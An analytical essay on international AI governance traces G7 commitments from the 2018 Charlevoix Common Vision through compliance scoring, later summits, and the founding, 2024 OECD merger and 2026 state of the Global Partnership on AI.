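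But the Common Vision is also a separate document. According to the catalogue entry for Global Affairs Canada's *Charlevoix common vision for the future of artificial intelligence* (2018), it is one of eight declarations that the leaders issued on 9 June. Its commitments begin "We, the Leaders of the G7, commit to" and do not mention the communiqué. Trump's order concerned the communiqué, and his complaints were about tariffs and Trudeau's remarks.

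The leaders also had ways to show that a member disagreed. The communiqué's paragraph on the Paris climate agreement named the European Union and every member country except the United States. Only five countries agreed to a separate charter on plastics in the oceans. The AI text has no such exception, so all seven leaders probably adopted it, and it probably still stood after the quarrel. Trump's tweets did not settle whether his order extended to the separate declarations. The AI text was not legally binding, so the United States had no legal commitment to withdraw from.

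### Did governments keep their promises?

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, checks whether members do what they promise at summits. Its volunteers select some of the commitments and look through public documents and news reports for what each member did. They give each of the seven countries and the European Union +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. The group then averages the scores and converts the result into a percentage:

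percentage = (average + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

An average of +0.5 becomes 75 per cent. If every member complied only partially, the average would be 0 and the group would report 50 per cent.

The group counted 315 commitments that the leaders made at Charlevoix. The *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) reviewed 20 of them. *The G7 from Charlevoix to Biarritz* (Emorine, 2020) assessed five that matched French priorities, none of which came from the Common Vision.

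Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, divided the twelve AI commitments into 23 parts and listed a score for only one, the part of commitment 8 on workforce development and retraining, which scored 75 per cent. A government could keep that promise with a retraining scheme that has little to do with AI. Kirton gave no scores for the promises on privacy, bias, safety or trade.

At their next summit, in Biarritz in 2019, the leaders made only one commitment on AI, by Kirton's count. They promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", share research and best practices, and bring international initiatives together. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd 2020) gave all eight members +1, or 100 per cent, for compliance.

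Byrd divided the promise into four parts: exploring ways to understand AI better, exploring ways to share results, exploring ways to share best practices, and acting to support international best practices. The test was easy because a government needed only three of the four for full marks, and could get them by exploring alone. The first evidence Byrd gave for Canada was a joint initiative with France on 26 August 2019, one day before the period under review began. The next item, a federal promise of C$10 million over five years for a centre of AI expertise in Montreal, was stronger evidence.

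Scores like these can show that a government did something that fits the wording of a promise. They also allow comparisons between members, such as France's 100 per cent and Italy's 60 across Emorine's five commitments. Politicians sometimes pay attention to the scores. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, quoted the group's figure of 87 per cent for Germany in 2015.

The compliance scores cannot show that a government acted because of its promise. G7 countries would probably have run retraining programmes without the Common Vision. The scores also do not measure how hard a promise was to keep, so the rise from 75 to 100 per cent does not mean that governments took AI more seriously after Biarritz. Kirton reported average compliance of 92 per cent on AI, compared with 78 per cent across all subjects. Four AI commitments out of more than a hundred are too few to support Kirton's conclusion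 that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits.

### From Hiroshima to Evian

AI then almost disappeared from the leaders' texts. Kirton counted no AI commitments in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022. The subject returned in 2023, when Japan again held the presidency and ChatGPT had drawn attention to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, leaders at the Hiroshima summit asked ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which began that October.

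The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the OECD runs a system for reporting how they apply it. The code is closer to Japan's 2016 proposal than to either 2018 text because it again deals with what developers should do. The leaders now described their goal as "trustworthy AI", in line with "shared democratic values".

Canada's next summit, at Kananaskis in June 2025, returned to the theme of growth. The G7 (2025) leaders still wrote of a "human-centric approach", but now as a way "to grow prosperity". They also wanted AI that "promotes our national security", a purpose missing from the Common Vision. Commitment 7, on smaller companies, had grown into an "AI Adoption Roadmap", which the Prime Minister of Canada published as an annex. When G7 ministers met in Montreal again that December, the G7 (2025) declaration also included "human-centric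 approach", a phrase that had by then been in use for eight years.

Kirton found that only 8 of the 47 commitments in the leaders' AI statement recognised any risks and one promoted gender equality, compared with 21 and eight of the 24 at Charlevoix. The figure of 21 is generous, because it must include some of the promises about training, participation or investment. Even so, the texts show a clear change of emphasis.

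At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders also adopted a "common vision" for quantum technologies, which use the physics of very small particles for computing and measurement. They reused the 2018 phrase "open and fair market environment" but added "among like-minded partners", and one of their methods was "preventing the leakage of sensitive technologies". This added to their 2018 aim of stopping other governments from forcing companies to give up technology.

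Before the Evian summit in June 2026, a US order had cut foreigners off from the newest models of the AI company Anthropic. At the summit, the leaders discussed access for "trusted partners". Such access depends on who the buyer is and whether the developer's home government consents, whereas the 2018 texts treated openness as a general rule for trade.

The leaders at Charlevoix had not planned for this kind of barrier. All their examples in commitment 12 are demands that a government makes of companies that want to operate in its market. The leaders seem to have assumed that these companies would be free to sell abroad. Other G7 members could cite the general language on open and fair markets against the US order, but the commitment does not address export restrictions. A small manufacturer in Ontario or Bavaria could follow commitment 7, build its work around an American model and then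 lose access because of a US government decision.

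## From the Canada–France proposal to the Global Partnership on AI

In the G7's two texts on AI from 2018, the ministers in Montreal promised a conference and a supporting role for the OECD, and the leaders at Charlevoix promised further dialogue. Neither text set up an organisation, but Canada and France proposed a permanent one in their joint statement of 7 June 2018, the day before the Charlevoix summit opened. Their proposal became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which started work two years later.

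In the joint statement, Canada and France called for an "international study group" to become a global point of reference for research on AI. Government experts would work with experts from science, industry and civil society, and a small permanent office would support them. The two governments wrote that the group "must be able to work independently". A task force would settle the details and report by the end of the year.

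The study group and the reference to human rights were Canada and France's own additions to the Montreal Statement. The Montreal meeting's main practical contribution was the conference, where the two governments made their next announcement. In a speech at GPAI's first summit, Trudeau traced the partnership to Charlevoix and admitted that "we weren't certain we would be able to pull together something real" (*Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau*, 2020).

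### The Montreal conference and the panel's mandate

About 150 people, selected by the G7 governments, attended the conference on 6 December 2018. Its theme was "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI", according to the Government of Canada. Specialists had written discussion papers for it.

*Accountability in AI* (Millar, Barron and colleagues, 2018), written by a Canadian and Japanese team, argued that the goal "cannot simply be to increase levels of trust in AI", because people can trust a system too much as well as too little. Its example was accidents in which drivers wrongly believed that an automated car could handle the road. Trust should match how reliably a system does its job. This is a better aim than the one in the Montreal Statement, where trust matters mainly because it helps adoption.

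Millar and colleagues also distinguished three meanings of accountability, a word the ministers had used without explanation. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, accountability could mean that the software can produce a reason, that a particular person or company must answer for the refusal, or that the bank and its supplier had procedures for finding bias in the software before using it. A bank could meet one of these standards without meeting the other two.

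*AI for Society* (2018), the paper on inclusion from Canada's innovation department (ISED), raised the question of how to share the gains from AI, which the ministers had left out. For example, only rich countries or hospitals might get the newest tools for detecting disease early. The paper suggested retraining and a broader social safety net for people who lose their jobs to automation. Both papers ended with questions for the participants, and neither represented the official view of the G7.

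At the conference, Trudeau, Bains and the French secretary of state for digital affairs announced the mandate of an International Panel on AI (IPAI). The panel would analyse AI "in order to guide AI policy development", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's website. It would write reports at its members' request, look for gaps in the work of bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations, and consider topics ranging from scientific advances to cultural diversity. The mandate did not repeat the earlier demand that the experts be able to work independently.

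The model for the AI panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess published climate research and governments approve the summaries. Andrew Wyckoff makes this connection in *A new institution for governing AI?* (Brookings, 2024). The comparison is limited because climate scientists mostly assess evidence about a physical process, while the AI panel was also to advise on trust, justice and human rights, where experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about what governments should do.

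### A new name and no launch

The G7's digital ministers discussed the panel in Paris in May 2019. The G7's *Chair's Summary* lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest. The United States attended but is not listed.

The next day, Canada and France published a draft declaration with ten values for members to share, including transparency, democratic values, sustainable development and narrower digital divides. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) describes their plan to launch the panel at the Biarritz summit that August. The panel would have a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts.

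The launch did not happen. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders merely "acknowledge" the initiative, alongside "other related initiatives". They already call it the Global Partnership on AI.

Wyckoff wrote that the name changed because the United States joined, and that the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The new name appeared nine months before the United States joined, so his order of events must be wrong. Canada and France may still have changed the name to make it easier for the United States to join. According to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*, he is a former director of the OECD's science, technology and innovation work, so he was in a good position to hear about such motives. But his article also puts the Canadian and French presidencies of the G7 a year too early, so its dates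 are not fully reliable.

### Why the United States refused and then joined

By January 2020 the United States was the only G7 country outside the project. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, argued that the project looked overly bureaucratic and could hold back American technology companies, according to Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence* (2020). At the time, the White House was urging its European allies to avoid overregulation.

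Kay Mathiesen, a philosopher at Northeastern, replied that the G7 had no power to impose regulations on American industry, so joining a group that did research and made recommendations could hardly put the United States behind. Mathiesen also thought the country would do better to argue its case from inside, while the project was still taking shape. Mathiesen was right about the G7's legal power, but the Americans could still have worried about the panel's influence. Its mandate was to guide policy, and other governments might have turned its advice into rules for American companies.

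Cédric O, the French digital minister, replied that if Western countries did not want a Chinese model of AI, used to control the population, "then you need to set up some rules that must be common" (TNW, *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence*, 2020). This was an awkward way to persuade Washington, which feared common rules.

The Trump administration changed its position that May, adopting the argument about China but not the common rules. Michael Kratsios, by then the chief technology officer, said that Chinese companies were trying to shape United Nations standards on facial recognition and surveillance, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*. His opinion article, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), cited reports that China was using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic.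 Kratsios admitted that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but called this one important as a check on China, according to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*.

According to Manufacturing Business Technology, Kratsios also said that the group's scope had changed after a year of negotiations, in which American officials had pressed for a clear understanding that it would not set standards or make policy. Both reasons probably mattered. China's use of AI for surveillance was already publicly known in January, when the United States was still refusing to join, so concern about China alone does not explain the timing. The United States also held the G7 presidency in 2020, and if it had kept refusing, it would have chaired the G7 while staying out of its main AI project.

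On 28 May 2020 the G7's science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership in a declaration on COVID-19, which credited the Canadian and French presidencies with the idea (G7, 2020). The partnership began on 15 June with fifteen founding members: the seven G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union.

### What was left of the panel

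The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out the members' purpose. It keeps much of the panel's vocabulary, including "human-centric" and the Canada–France list of values, but the work had changed.

| Subject | Panel's mandate, December 2018 | GPAI's founding statement, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Analysis to guide AI policy | Research and practical projects to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" |
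| Shared basis | Human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and growth | The same, with democratic values and the OECD's recommendation on AI |
| Law | "Governance, Laws and Justice" among the suggested themes | No separate working group; the OECD leads on policy |
| Business | "Acceptance and Adoption of AI" among the suggested themes | A working group on innovation and commercialisation |
| Organisation | Working groups, with no host named | A secretariat at the OECD and centres in Montreal and Paris |
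| First priority | None | Responding to COVID-19 |

The panel could never have passed rules, so the important change was to its advice. Under the 2018 mandate, experts could have assessed how governments should regulate automated hiring, for example. The 2020 statement made it more natural for them to build a tool that employers could use to test hiring software, and to leave the policy to the OECD.

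The new text did not make this completely clear, because the members still wrote that GPAI would "guide the responsible development and use of AI", which an expert could easily read as an invitation to advise on policy. The partnership's terms of reference, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, kept the older aim to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" and added gender equality and environmental benefit.

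### Why GPAI rests on the OECD AI Principles

An expert group had worked on the AI Principles since 2018, and OECD countries adopted them in May 2019 as a formal but non-binding recommendation. The OECD describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It updated them in 2024.

They have two parts. The first applies to everyone who develops or uses AI and consists of five principles:

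- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should be able to understand when they are dealing with AI and challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- The organisations and individuals behind them should be accountable.

In the second part, the OECD asks governments to invest in research, support access to data and computing, adapt their policies, prepare workers and cooperate with each other. Many of these subjects had appeared in the Montreal Statement, but the OECD turned them into a more orderly standard and addressed human rights separately.

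Wyckoff credits the United States with suggesting that GPAI be based on the OECD Principles. This was convenient because the United States had already accepted them. The ten values that Canada and France had drafted for the panel would have required a new negotiation, and a separate list might have competed with the OECD's. India and Singapore, which are not OECD members, could sign up to the same wording in an annex to GPAI's terms of reference.

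The Principles are broad enough for governments with very different policies to accept. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. The United States later hoped to build a counterweight to China based on these values, though China had already endorsed a version of them.

GPAI's founding statement is more useful than the Montreal Statement to someone who objects to police using face recognition at a demonstration, because GPAI's members promised to support AI that is consistent with human rights. The critic could quote that promise to a government, but would have to take the case to a court, because GPAI does not hear complaints or rule on what its members do.

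### Two centres and four working groups

GPAI began with four working groups. The Montreal centre supported the two on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, run by the French computer science institute Inria, supported the other two, on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The centres gave the experts administrative and research help and organised their yearly meeting. The secretariat was based at the OECD in Paris.

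Canada committed up to C$15 million over five years, but Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported that the other members' contributions were still unknown at the launch. Funding became a problem. Wyckoff explained for Brookings that governments find it very hard to give money to a centre that belongs to another government, and Canada and France had attracted members partly by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary. There was also staff turnover, and the early momentum faded.

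The two centres also left two countries in control of the substantive work. Other members, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute to it. Experts had joined believing they would recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that they produce practical tools. According to Wyckoff, the result was frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs".

### The 2024 merger

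An agreement between Canada, France and the OECD to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members negotiated that year but failed to agree on a new one. They extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and formed a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a lasting arrangement. The concept note by GPAI (2024) records the failure but does not explain it. The disputes over money and control that Wyckoff described are a likely cause.

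The working group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. On 7 March the members' executive council chose the joint partnership. The first option might have given GPAI more independence, but members would have had less than four months to find a new host for the secretariat.

The final version reached ministers on 26 June and would be approved automatically if nobody commented within two days. India, which chaired GPAI, announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

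The concept note addressed several of the old complaints. All OECD and GPAI countries would take part "on an equal footing", and the OECD's regular budget would provide most of the secretariat's funding. Members that did not already pay into that budget would contribute €20,000 a year, down from €54,000. The Montreal and Paris centres would remain, along with a third in Tokyo, but they would attend the main meetings as observers. Their own governments would continue to fund them.

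The new arrangement gave governments firm control over what GPAI publishes. For example, if experts wanted to write a report on police use of face recognition, the secretariat would draft an outline with them and take it to a steering group of governments and outside representatives. The plenary, where every member government has a seat, would then comment on the outline and later decide whether to approve the full report. Because the plenary decides by consensus, any one government could block the report, including a government whose police it discussed.

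The experts could publish the work themselves under an "affiliated brand", but without money from the partnership's budget and only after giving members three weeks to comment. They needed governments' consent to speak in GPAI's name, which made them less independent than the study group of 2018. Official approval need not make a report useless, since governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports. The merger also gave the experts a better chance of being heard by governments, and Wyckoff thought it would give GPAI's work a direct route into OECD policy.

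### GPAI in 2026

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union, with more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired a meeting of its ministerial council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. The council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members.

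Saudi Arabia's membership fits badly with the reasons the United States gave for joining. Kratsios had presented GPAI as a project of democracies against authoritarian uses of AI, and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. New members must commit to the values in the OECD Principles and show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights", but existing members decide by consensus whether a country has done so. A wider membership may spread the Principles further but also make it less clear what a country has to do to meet them.

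One current project is the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a public database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which GPAI's members want to expand. National contact points can add entries, and OECD analysts update them. An official drafting a law on AI in hiring could use the database to see how other governments regulate it.

Entries in the database can be out of date. GPAI's own entry, the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), was updated by an analyst on 27 May 2026 but still described the four original working groups and only two centres. An official who relied on it would have missed both the merger and the Tokyo centre. The figure of 80 measures the database's coverage, not whether any government has changed a policy after using it.

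GPAI's members are also working on a policy toolkit for other countries, an analysis of AI agents, and ways to make reporting under the Hiroshima code of conduct easier. In their summary of the New Delhi meeting, ministers wrote of GPAI's "growing relevance and influence" and of "important bridges" between research and policy (GPAI, 2026). This is the closest thing to a reply to Wyckoff, who thought GPAI's diplomatic success in recruiting members was easier to demonstrate than the value of anything its experts had produced.

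The ministers' main evidence was again membership. GPAI had 29 members before the merger, and most of the increase since then came in July 2024, when the remaining OECD countries all joined. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since. Wyckoff's verdict also needs some caution, because as a former OECD director he had reason to favour a merger with the OECD, and he gave it too early to judge how the merged body would perform. But the ministers did not name a law or government decision that GPAI's work had changed.
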